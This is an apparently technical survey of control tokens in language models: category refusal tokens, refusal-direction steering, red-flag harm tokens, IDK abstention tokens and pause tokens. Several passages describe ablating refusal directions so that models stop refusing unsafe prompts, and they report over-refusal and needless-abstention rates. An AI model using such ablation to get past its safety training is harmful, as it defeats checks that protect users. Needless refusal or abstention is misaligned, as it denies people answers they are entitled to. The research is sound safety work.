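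The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single token. A threshold of 0.1 on that token affects every prompt with a refusal probability between 0.1 and 0.5, whatever the reason for refusing. The same threshold on two category tokens has no effect on most other prompts. A fairer test would pick the single-token threshold that catches the same number of additional bad requests, then compare the false refusals. The category-token model's best F1 score is only 0.006 higher than the single-token model's score without a threshold. The main benefit of category tokens is that developers can adjust some kinds of refusal without affecting the rest.

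Jain and colleagues tested that more directly by suppressing the category tokens. Refusals of one kind could fall without much change in the others, except for humanizing requests.

Overlap between categories probably explains this. When a program suppresses a token, the most probable remaining token takes its place. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the humanizing token, 0.3 to the indeterminate token and 0.2 to the respond token, it still refuses when the humanizing token is suppressed. CoCoNot's humanizing requests seem prone to such overlap. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label another model's internal features specific to these requests, and the labels included stock tips and exact predictions of the future, which could just as well count as indeterminate.

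Independent changes in each category's refusal rate are better evidence that the tokens classify requests than that they steer replies. Suppressing a token affects only the prompts where the model would otherwise have chosen it, so if the model sorts requests accurately, suppression will be selective even if all five refusal tokens have the same effect on the reply. To test steering, someone could force a mismatched token, such as the unsupported token on a dangerous request, and check which reason the model gives.

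### Sweeping thresholds without writing replies

A full threshold sweep takes more work with six possible tokens, because each prompt may need six replies, or 8,274 for the 1,379 test prompts, and a judge has to label every one. Jain and colleagues therefore describe a sweep that skips the replies. It runs the model once on each prompt (a single forward pass), stores the control tokens' probabilities and counts the prompt as refused if the rule would produce a refusal token. Trying a new threshold or selection of categories then takes only arithmetic on the stored probabilities.

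The low-compute sweep assumes that replies always follow their tokens. The actual false refusal rate also depends on how often the model answers after a refusal token and how often it refuses after the respond token. If both mismatches are rare and their rates stay about the same across thresholds, the sweep still ranks thresholds correctly by false refusal rate.

The threshold sweep can't detect a model that keeps refusing after the respond token, which is one possible cause of the floor in the experiment on temporal questions. At a high enough threshold, the sweep would show no false refusals for such a model. It is a good way to narrow down the thresholds, but a developer should generate real replies at the few that look best.

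### What category tokens change inside the model

The residual stream of a transformer is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. To find out how a model represents refusal, researchers often average these vectors over prompts it refuses and subtract the average over prompts it answers. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a refusal direction r. They can then add r to a vector x with strength α, or project it out:

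adding: x′ = x + αr

removing: x′ = x − (x · r) r

A direction that researchers add to change behaviour is called a steering vector.

Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, used a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with category refusal tokens, probably the one Jain posted on Hugging Face. They found separable directions in its residual stream that correspond to the categories, and built a steering vector from each. For each prompt, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) determines whether to steer the model towards or away from refusal.

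They also learned a single vector that mixes the category directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so they first rescaled the activations to even out the variation, which is called whitening. They also used directions at right angles to each other. The mixed vector also worked on other variants of the same architecture without further training.

Both kinds of steering reduced refusals of benign prompts and increased refusals of harmful ones. In Alagharu and colleagues' results, as listed by Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, the model refused 1.58% of CoCoNot's contrast prompts and 3.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution. It refused 96.1% of the prompts that call for refusal in CoCoNot and 84.35% of those in WildGuard. These scores are good, but Wizwand doesn't list the model's scores before steering, so we can't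 tell from them how much the steering contributed.

A model like this should have separable directions. The logit of category token k is the dot product of the last layer's output vector h with the token's row w_k in the output matrix. If the model ranks the right category first, w_k · h is larger than w_j · h for every other category j, so learning the training task is enough to make the vectors for different categories linearly separable. They may not be separable in earlier layers, and steering along one direction may affect more than one kind of refusal.

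### One knob or several

Joad and colleagues looked for the same kind of structure in chat models without refusal tokens. They studied 11 categories of refusal, including CoCoNot's five, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each category they computed a direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. The table gives the cosine similarities between the CoCoNot directions in Gemma.

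| | Incomplete | Indeterminate | Safety | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Incomplete | | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Indeterminate | | | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Safety | | | | 0.69 |

Directions computed from repeated samples of one category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, so the differences between categories aren't noise. The similarities between categories are harder to interpret, because each direction is computed by subtracting an average taken over the same pool of benign prompts. Even if two category averages and the benign average were equal in length and at right angles to each other, the two resulting directions would have a cosine of 0.5.

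Although the directions differ, adding any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse, but also 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The safety directions took effect at lower strengths, with a similar trade-off. The humanizing direction at strength 60 led to refusals of 100% of the prompts that should be refused and 66% of those that should be answered. With the direction for help with crimes at strength 30, these rates were 98% and 66%.

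Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared knob for whether the model refuses. Their results include at least one exception, since the incomplete direction left Qwen's refusal rate at 50%, the same as without steering.

The reason for refusing did vary. On 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals under the humanizing direction cited the limits of what it is or can do. Under the incomplete direction, 76% treated the request as unclear. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, the steered model replied that it didn't know what the user meant. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the humanizing direction most often produced safety reasons.

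Removing directions was more selective. After Joad and colleagues projected out a safety direction, Gemma almost never refused requests from SorryBench, a set of unsafe prompts, but it still refused 45% of the humanizing, indeterminate and unsupported requests and 34% of the incomplete ones, all of which it had refused before. Removing the direction for a single category usually had little effect on a mixed set of prompts. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 undid at most about 14% of refusals. Removing directions built from all the categories together undid 43% to 79% on average, depending on how the researchers picked the prompts.

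Simple geometry could explain much of the contrast between adding and removing. Suppose the model has a shared refusal direction u, and r lies at an angle θ to it. Adding αr moves the vector by α cos θ along u, so even a poorly aligned direction works if α is large enough. Removing r leaves a fraction sin² θ of the component along u. At cos θ = 0.5, doubling α makes up for the poor alignment when adding, but removal still leaves 75% of the refusal signal.

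Many directions can therefore turn refusals on, but only well-aligned ones can turn them off, so a shared control over refusal is weak evidence against separate components for separate reasons. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also found multi-dimensional cones in which every direction mediates refusal, which is more structure than a single direction.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found clearer signs of separate components in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, and the model still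 refused every question about itself. Switching off the 250 features most associated with questions about the model cut refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, and the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

The second effect is smaller than it looks. When another language model scored the replies, the model's compliance with questions about itself had changed little, because it mostly replaced formal refusals with deflections.

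The directions for the two categories were about 75° apart. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction on questions about the model, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but in different words. The median number of words and phrases about harm or refusal rose from 1 to 11 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect on the median, and the reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Each test used only ten prompts, and the list of phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the change is a move towards stock refusals. The result still supports Joad and colleagues' finding that a direction can change the stated reason without changing the decision.

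Steering can also be imprecise in models that take images. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a steering direction increased refusals based on missing visual evidence in most conditions, but it also produced generic refusals and turned some refusals into answers.

### Why the findings might differ

Architecture alone can't explain the disagreement, since Alagharu and colleagues and Joad and colleagues both tested Llama 3 8B models. Training is a more likely explanation. In an ordinary chat model, refusals for different reasons often begin with the same words, such as "I can't". Just before the reply, where Joad and colleagues measured Gemma's activations, the model mainly has to predict whether such an opening comes next. A model with category tokens has to predict the reason at that same position. The ordinary model could therefore plausibly rely on one shared direction there,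 and the token-trained model on several.

The transfer result suggests that token training doesn't create all of this structure. If the mixed vector from Alagharu and colleagues also works on variants that never had category tokens, those variants must already contain some of it.

The steering procedures also differ. Joad and colleagues steered every prompt towards refusal, so more refusals of benign prompts were almost inevitable. The probe that Alagharu and colleagues used can steer benign prompts away from it. With a good enough probe, even a single control shared by all the categories would reduce false refusals and increase correct ones, so improving both doesn't show that the categories have separate effects.

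A direct test would be to steer along one category's direction and measure refusals in the other four, in both a model with category tokens and a model with a single refusal token. Jain has posted both models on Hugging Face, and their names suggest that they differ only in their refusal tokens.

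## Tokens that report harm or ignorance in the middle of a text

A refusal token comes before the answer, so its probability is a forecast based only on the prompt. But a reply can start harmlessly and turn dangerous in the third paragraph, and a model may have learned most of a person's biography but not the birthplace. Two other control tokens can appear at any position in the text. The red flag token signals that the text is harmful or about to become harmful, and the IDK token (for "I don't know") signals that the model can't reliably predict what comes next.

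The score at the t-th token of the answer, a_t, is p(c | x, a_1 … a_(t−1)). It changes as the model writes, and reading it takes almost no extra compute because the softmax already computes it.

A running score also creates more chances for a false alarm. A program that raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds T effectively applies the threshold to the highest score in the reply. If each position had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens would trigger one about 9.5% of the time. Neighbouring positions are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but long replies still need a stricter threshold than short ones.

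### Training a red flag

The developers of the red flag token, which dates from February 2025, started from small chat models that already refuse many requests: versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5. They took harmful prompts with harmful replies and inserted the flag into each reply at a random position, more often near the start. If the flag lands at position i, the loss has the form

loss = 3 · [− log p(flag | x, a_1 … a_(i−1))] + 1 · D_after + 8 · D_harmless

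The first term is the usual training loss, applied to the flag. Each D is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. D_after compares the new model's predictions after the flag with the original model's predictions for the same text without the flag. D_harmless compares the two models on ordinary conversations.

D_harmless limits false alarms. The original model never writes the flag. If the new model moves a share ε of its probability to the flag and keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, its divergence from the original at that position is −ln(1 − ε). This is about 0.01 when ε is 1% and 2.3 when ε is 90%, so the penalty is small for a low flag probability but large for a confident false alarm.

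The weights 3 and 8 also set the score for ambiguous text. If a passage is equally likely to come from a harmful or a harmless reply in the training data, training minimises −3 ln p − 8 ln(1 − p), which gives a score of p = 3/11, or about 0.27, instead of 0.5. So the score isn't a calibrated probability of harm, even with a perfect fit.

In principle, the flag depends on what the model writes, not on what the user asks, so a dangerous request that the model declines shouldn't raise it. *ForeSight* (2026) also classifies the response rather than the request, but does so much earlier. It labels each finished response as harmful or not, then trains a separate predictor to infer that label from the model's internal activations after a single generated token. This predictor forecasts harm, whereas the red flag token can respond to the harmful passage itself.

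When the flag appears, the software around the model can stop the reply, hide it or log it for review. The developers compared their token with a version fixed at one position, and with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks to make it resist them. The fixed-position version performed poorly under attempts to undo the safety training. Adversarial training improved safety, but it gives a developer no threshold to adjust. The flag offered a range of trade-offs between detection and false alarms, and combining it with adversarial training added more. The flag did much less well against attackers with full access to the model's weights.

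The flag also worked much later in a text than it had appeared in training. The training conversations each had a single exchange, but the developers tested the flag by adding harmful requests after 50 harmless conversations of varying length, some approaching 2,000 tokens. They saw no decline in the model's ability to predict the flag as the text grew longer. In the conversation they plotted, the flag's probability stayed low through the harmless replies and rose sharply at the harmful one. The probability also rose when someone else had already written the opening of the harmful reply, in which case a token at the start of the answer would come too early to help.

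The flag training appears to reduce ordinary ability only slightly, if at all. The developers stored it in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that anyone can add to a finished model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics raised its score on a standard test from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% after one safety adapter was then added, and 59.4% when the flag adapter was applied twice. These results cover only one skill, and the developers say that their method has many settings to tune and that they could do little tuning on a single graphics processor.

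### Whether a flag changes what follows

The term D_after is designed to keep the flag from steering the text that follows. It trains the model to continue after the flag as the original model would have continued without it, so p(a | x, flag) stays close to p(a | x). The developers wanted this so that a false alarm wouldn't damage the answer. It also means that suppressing the flag doesn't make a reply safer, since the model would write the same harmful text and the operator would lose the warning.

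The later version of the work also steers the model through the prompt, which includes examples where the model stops after a flag and reasons about whether the text is really harmful. These examples are enough to make the model do the same after its own flags, without further training. It then steers its reply away from harmful content, or carries on if the flag was a mistake. Because the examples determine what the model does after a flag, a developer can choose between a silent report and an intervention without retraining. But the intervention is only as reliable as the model's reasoning, and a user who controls the whole prompt could supply different examples.

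A harm token can also steer generation through a search procedure outside the model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag at random positions in unsafe pretraining text, and never in safe text. During generation, the search compares possible continuations and penalises those likely to lead to the tag. Because the tag's probability is enough to classify a continuation, the tag never has to appear in the reply.

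The tags take up 5% of the length of an unsafe text, which limits the score. If the surrounding words don't show where a tag will fall, a perfectly fitted model gives it a probability of only about 0.05 at each position, even in text that is certainly unsafe. This matters little in a search that only compares continuations, but a simple alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would never go off. The limit disappears if the loss leaves out the unsafe words, because the model is then no longer trained to predict them instead of the tag.

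The forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* describes steering a model by blocking certain tags. Developers label every sentence or line of code in the training data as good or bad with opening and closing tags. At run time, they start the reply inside a good passage and prevent the model from closing it or opening a bad one. In the training data, text labelled bad always follows a bad tag, so a model that can't write the tag should be less likely to write such text. This depends on accurate labelling, because the model can still write the kinds of bad text that labellers marked as good.

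*A2D* (2025) works with diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked positions and fill them in any order. Training replaces the harmful parts of a reply with the ordinary end-of-text token, so the model ends the text wherever it would have written something harmful. The same token flags the harm and stops the text at once, but a log of end tokens doesn't show whether a reply was interrupted or finished.

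*Beyond Safe Data* uses short written notes instead of a token. It inserts them into pretraining text at regular intervals, and each note assesses the safety of the text before it. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way classified safety more accurately and resisted attacks better. Unlike a single token, a note can give a reason, but it takes longer to write and has no single probability to compare against a threshold.

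### How the IDK token gets its probability

The IDK token needs no labels at all. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, continued the pretraining of existing models on ordinary text, about a billion tokens of it for Mistral 7B, and changed the loss wherever the model's top prediction was wrong. Normally, the target at each position gives a probability of 1 to the token that actually comes next, the gold token. Their loss moves a share λ of the target to the IDK token:

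target = (1 − λ) · gold + λ · IDK

λ = Π · (1 − p_gold / p_max)

Here p_gold is the probability the model gives the gold token, p_max is the probability it gives its top choice, and Π is a cap, set to 0.5. When the model's top choice is the gold token, p_gold equals p_max, so λ is 0 and the target is the normal one.

Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of". Suppose the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.50, "France" 0.20 and the IDK token 0.01, with the rest spread over other words. Then

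λ = 0.5 · (1 − 0.20 / 0.50) = 0.3

and the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. The loss is −0.7 ln 0.20 − 0.3 ln 0.01, or about 2.51, compared with 1.61 under the normal target. If we treat λ as a constant, the pressure on each token's logit is the target minus the current probability. "France" gets +0.50 instead of the normal +0.80, IDK gets +0.29 instead of −0.01, and "Germany" gets −0.50 either way. So the model still learns the right answer, though more slowly, and it also learns to hesitate.

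λ, which Cohen and colleagues call the uncertainty factor, measures how far the gold token's probability falls below that of the model's most probable token, which is slightly different from uncertainty. A model that gives "Germany" 0.90 and the gold token "France" 0.01 isn't uncertain, yet its λ is 0.49, nearly the maximum. If a model spreads its probability almost evenly over four cities, λ is close to zero whichever of them is right.

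This matters less than it might seem, because real ignorance tends to have a long tail. For a model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies of the next token, the average of λ is

Π · (1 − Σ_j p_j² / p_max)

With four equally likely options, this value is 0. With one option at 0.1 and 900 others at 0.001 each, it is about 0.45. The loss therefore trains the model to report ignorance when it has a weak favourite among many possibilities, such as the birthplace of an obscure person, but has very little effect when a few candidates are equally likely.

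### Preventing a model that always says "I don't know"

The cap Π = 0.5 means that the IDK token's target never exceeds the gold token's in any one training example. IDK can still have the largest target when averaged over many examples. Suppose the training text gives a different birthplace for each of ten obscure people, and the model can't tell the people apart. It wrongly predicts London each time, with λ = 0.4. The average target is then 0.4 for IDK and 0.06 for each of the ten real birthplaces, so the best prediction for another such person is IDK.

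Without safeguards, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere. The formula may encourage this, because once IDK is the top choice, its probability becomes p_max. A higher IDK probability then raises λ, which raises the IDK probability again, though the cap limits this loop.

Cohen and colleagues also added a penalty of −log(1 − p_IDK) wherever the model's top choice is correct. The penalty has the same form as the term that limits the red flag token's false alarms on harmless text. In their tests, it made the model produce the IDK token less often in place of a correct answer, and almost as often as before in place of a wrong one.

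Even with both safeguards, training broke down in the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters). The new token's embedding started out random, and the token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss became enormous, and at the worst point none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting embedding or a small initial bias towards the token might have prevented this.

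### Precision, recall and model size

The main tests were five sets of factual sentences for the model to complete. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The table gives averages over the five sets for Mistral 7B.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Threshold on the answer's first token | 68.0% | 39.7% |
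| Asking the model if its answer is true | 56.4% | 45.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 73.1% | 44.3% |
| IDK token | 76.4% | 44.6% |

Semantic entropy, as used here, means sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and answering only if more than half fall into one group. It came within about three points of the IDK token's precision, with nearly the same recall. The token's main advantage is therefore that it takes less compute at run time, since it needs no repeated samples. But it requires further pretraining, which Cohen and colleagues list as a limitation. Training on the same text with the normal loss barely changed the results, so the gain came from the new loss and not from the additional text.

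How much knowledge the IDK model loses depends on the test, though Cohen and colleagues describe the loss as small. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, recall fell from 35.5% to 20.5%. Out of 100 questions, the original model gets about 36 right and 64 wrong, while the IDK model gets about 20 right and 6 wrong and declines the other 74. It avoids nearly four mistakes for each correct answer it gives up, which is a good trade for a medical reference, where a wrong answer can do harm, but a poor one for a quiz that doesn't penalize wrong guesses. On TriviaQA, recall didn't fall, and wrong answers dropped from 48 to about 20 per 100 questions.

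*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that training a model to abstain can reduce errors either by withholding wrong answers or by correcting them. Nearly all the improvement here seems to come from withholding. Assuming the model's other answers didn't change, about 80% of the answers it withheld on PopQA were wrong, compared with 64.5% if it had withheld answers at random.

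These results are for a single operating point, because Cohen and colleagues counted whether the model wrote the IDK token and didn't sweep a threshold on its probability. They also tried other values of the cap Π, each of which needs a new training run. A higher cap caught more cases of ignorance but led to slightly more needless abstentions.

In the Pythia family of models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and in Mistral 7B, recall rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, while precision rose only slightly. Larger models know more facts, so one would expect higher recall even without the token. Cohen and colleagues found better evidence for an effect of size when they read 200 incorrect outputs from each of three models. In the 70-million-parameter model, 18.5% of these outputs were answers to questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 9% in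 Mistral. Mistral was also more likely to abstain in words such as "unknown" (16% vs. 7.5%), although the loss rewards only the token.

All of these models are old, and some newer small models may give the method less uncertainty to use. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often give every token of a short answer a probability above 0.999, even when the answer is wrong. In its example, a model with half a billion parameters showed no uncertainty about the token "D" but gave four different answers in five samples. At a probability of 0.999, all five samples would agree more than 99% of the time, so the sampling settings presumably differed. Still, if a model is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, its token probabilities are little help in telling them apart.

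### Labelled harm and unlabelled mistakes

Models learn to use the red flag token from text that somebody has labeled harmful. Labeling takes work, and the token's use depends on the labeler's idea of harm, but the labels have a clear meaning and can be used to train any model. Models also learn to associate the token with harm in languages they don't officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3.

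Labels for the IDK token come from comparing the model's guess with the actual next token, so every position of every text can be labelled automatically. Each label is specific to that model at that moment, and it doesn't distinguish ignorance from ordinary unpredictability. After "For lunch I had", a model will usually guess wrong, and more knowledge wouldn't help. In long outputs the token is so likely to appear that Cohen and colleagues ignored it when they tested summarisation. Scores fell by at most 0.3 points, so the training had done little harm to the writing itself. They suggest applying the loss only where the next token is something like a name. The IDK token can currently appear anywhere, but the evidence that it is useful comes from short factual answers.

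Neither kind of training makes the token steer the text that follows it. D_after is designed to remove the red flag's influence. The IDK token appears only in the training targets, never in the text the model reads, so its input embedding gets no training signal in a model with separate input and output matrices. If the model kept writing after an IDK token, it would be responding to a token it had never been trained to read. In practice, the software stops there and counts the question as unanswered. Suppressing the IDK token is more useful than suppressing the red flag, because the user then gets the model's best guess.

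### Later ways to train "I don't know"

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), a successor from the Korean company Naver and two universities, argues that replacing an answer token with IDK forces a trade-off between accuracy and abstention. The criticism also covers SEAL, a 2025 method that likewise moves probability to a special token when the top prediction is wrong. The paper's own model answers first, then adds the IDK token if its confidence is low. When asked where the host of *Pressure Pad* was born, it writes "Glasgow, Scotland", which is wrong, followed by the IDK token.

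To find out what Llama 3.2 3B knew, they sampled five answers to each training question and had another model grade them. If all five were wrong, they appended the token to the correct answer. They also weighted each example by (5k + 1)/6, where k is the share of sampled answers that were correct, so a question the model always got wrong counts a sixth as much as one it always got right.

The weights make the model less likely to produce IDK. If known and unknown questions are equally common and the model can't tell which kind a question is, an ideal fit gives IDK a probability of (1/6) / (1/6 + 1), or 1/7. This probably contributes to the low rate of needless warnings. On HaluEval, a general question set, IDK followed 11.4% of the correct answers, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning, an earlier method that adds an expression of doubt to answers the model doesn't know.

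| Test | Answers that were wrong | IDK tokens on wrong answers | Wrong answers with an IDK token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 70% | 92% | about 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82% | 91% | about 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 37% | 78% | about 22% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. A model that added the token to every answer would score 82% in the middle column on MedQA, so 91% is a modest improvement. The 78% on SciQ is more impressive, but the model left the token off nearly four in five of its wrong SciQ answers. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of normal fine-tuning on all three tests. In this version, the token comes after the answer, so it can only classify the answer, not improve it.

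Other methods use no special token. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that IDK tuning requires extra training and may not carry over to new models and tasks, and proposes a method that needs no training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds 0.5. The rewards therefore set the threshold for answering during training, and changing it requires retraining the model.

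Models that abstain in words can also be poorly calibrated. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured abstention on 34.5% of answerable questions. In the smaller Gemma models, instruction tuning raised needless abstention even as accuracy improved, so missing knowledge can't fully explain it. The gap closed only in the largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

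Much stronger models can also misjudge when to abstain. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave five recent models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. When GPT-6-Astra had to choose one of the four answers, it was right 53.8% of the time. With the option, it abstained on 96.4% of attempts and was right on 98.4% of the rest. The forced score of 53.8% would mean that it could answer about 38% of the questions without guessing, if it guessed at random on the others. That is roughly ten times the share it answered when it could abstain. GPT-5.6-Terra abstained on only 63.7% of attempts and got barely half of its remaining answers right.

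## Pause tokens, inserted by the trainer or requested by the model

The IDK token marks a place where the model would probably guess wrong, and the software then leaves the question unanswered. A pause token instead gives the model more computation before it has to guess. The token has no content, and the software ignores the model's predictions until the model has read the last pause.

Jain and colleagues count pause tokens among the tokens that both classify and steer, but the original pause token doesn't classify anything, because the model isn't trained to predict it. A newer method adds a separate token that the model outputs to request a pause, and the model is trained to predict that token.

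### How a pause adds computation

A transformer computes one vector per token in each layer. If the prompt has K tokens, the first word of the answer can draw on K vectors per layer, however hard the question is. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended M copies of a pause token to the prompt, so that each layer computes K + M vectors before the model answers. A 30-token prompt with 10 pause tokens gives 40 vectors per layer.

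The idea had precedents. According to *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), Herel and Mikolov put "thinking tokens" between the inputs of a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, and found that this improved its predictions of the answers to complex calculations.

Pause tokens contain no information about the question, but the vectors computed at their positions can still be useful. Each position can attend to the whole prompt, so one vector might hold the dates in a passage while another holds the names. Goyal and colleagues speculate that this is why pauses help with questions about a text. Pause tokens add almost no parameters. In their model, the pause embedding has 1,024 numbers, about a millionth of the total.

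The model processes all the pauses in parallel, so they add computation, but with L layers, information still passes through only L steps in sequence. But when a model writes out its reasoning, it has to finish each token before it can start the next, so M tokens give it roughly M · L steps in sequence.

### Training with pauses

Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. Web text isn't divided into questions and answers, so they inserted pauses at random positions, adding one for every ten tokens of a 2,048-token sequence, and trimmed the result back to 2,048 tokens. The model therefore saw about 10% less real text than a standard model trained on the same number of tokens.

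Suppose the training text is "Paris is the capital" and the trainer inserts two pause tokens before "capital". The loss skips the positions at "the" and at the first pause, because the next token at each is a pause. The loss applies as usual at the second pause, where the next token is "capital". The model still has to predict "capital", but two positions later than it would without the pauses.

In fine-tuning, the researchers appended the same number of pause tokens to every prompt for a task and computed the loss only on the answer. At inference, the software appended the pause tokens again, usually as many as in fine-tuning, and started reading the model's output after the last one.

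### What the pauses achieved

The 1-billion-parameter model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the standard one on eight of nine tasks. Its largest gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. It also gained 8 points on CommonsenseQA, but on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because Goyal and colleagues tried 10 and 50 pauses on each task and reported the better result.

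The smaller model improved on only six tasks, although one might expect pauses to help small models most, since they have the least capacity. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that a small model can't carry out enough different computations to use the extra positions.

The best number of pauses depended on the task. On GSM8K, 10 pauses worked best and 50 were no better than none, while 10 were too few for SQuAD. A model fine-tuned with 10 pauses still did well when given 5 to 25, but when given none, it did worse than a model trained without pauses.

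More pauses don't seem to help more on harder problems. *Seq-VCR* (2024) tried 2, 4, 6 and 8 pauses on four-digit and five-digit multiplication, found no relation between the number of pauses and the difficulty of the task, and settled on two. It suggests this may be because all the pauses share one embedding.

When Goyal and colleagues used pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and performance on GSM8K fell. Using pauses only in pretraining gave clear gains on just two tasks, so most of the benefit must come from the extra computation at inference. Adding 10 or 50 full stops to a standard model's prompt didn't help.

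Fine-tuning alone did even worse on newer models. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) tested it with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, and the models with pauses scored below the originals in all nine cases. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 82.4% to 78.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

This comparison puts the pauses at a disadvantage, though, because the original Qwen model wrote an average of 1,205 tokens per problem, much of it presumably intermediate steps. The version with pauses used 142, and if 128 of those were the inserted pauses, only about 14 were left for the answer. But a model fine-tuned on answers alone, without pauses, got 85.8% with 394 tokens, so the pauses were a poor substitute for even a short written solution.

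Meaningless tokens can work much better if the model generates them itself. Ramji and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write a short sequence from 64 reserved tokens before answering, and it scored 90.8% on MATH-500 with 144 tokens in total. The training was far more elaborate, starting from written-out reasoning and ending with reinforcement learning. But unlike pauses, each of these tokens can depend on the one before, which adds depth to the computation, and the model's choice among 64 symbols can carry information. Shuffling the sequence, which would have no effect on identical pauses, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

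### A token without a decision

Goyal and colleagues masked the loss on predicting the pauses because they wanted the pauses only to delay the answer, and thought that training the model to produce them would be a pointless distraction. As with any masked control token, training doesn't tie the pause token's probability to the prompt, so a developer can't use that probability to find out which questions need more computation.

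Removing the mask wouldn't fix this. In pretraining, the pauses fall at random, so the best prediction would be a probability of about 0.1 at every position. In fine-tuning, every prompt for a task ends with the same number of pauses, so the model would learn to predict them with near certainty whether the question was easy or hard. The model can only learn to decide when to pause if the training data contain pauses where they are useful and omit them elsewhere.

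Other rules for placing pauses have the same problem. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) puts a pause after every paragraph of a long text to help the model spread its attention over the whole text. A model trained to predict those pauses would learn to recognise the ends of paragraphs.

The original pause token steers the model in a weak sense, because it affects what follows. If it works, the model gives a better answer to the same question, but the token doesn't select a kind of text the way a refuse token does. Whoever sets M, the number of pause tokens, decides how long the model pauses, and M is the same for every prompt in a task.

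### What theory says about the added power

Two 2025 papers proved exactly what transformers can compute with pauses by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. TC⁰ is a larger class that also allows threshold gates, which turn on when at least a set number of their inputs are on.

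London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, first considered transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. These can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰ without pauses, but can solve all of them with polynomially many pauses.

In the proof, each pause stands for one gate or one wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers reproduce one layer of the circuit: the first copies values along the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. Without pauses, the n input positions are the only workspace. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can then imitate the transformer, and AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits than that. (This argument allows separate weights for each input length. If one simple procedure has to generate the weights for all lengths, the proven gap is weaker.)

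If the number of bits of precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, transformers with pauses can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved the same for a slightly idealised form of attention. They translate a problem into a logical formula with k variables and use n^k pauses, one for each possible assignment of values to the variables. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, later showed that such results depend on the number of bits and the depth, and hold for different kinds of attention and model widths. At this higher, logarithmic precision, however, London and Kanade couldn't prove that transformers without pauses are weaker.

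These theorems don't explain the gains on SQuAD. For a 1,000-token prompt, n² pauses would be a million, but Goyal and colleagues used at most 50 in their main tests. The theorems also concern what a model can compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting.

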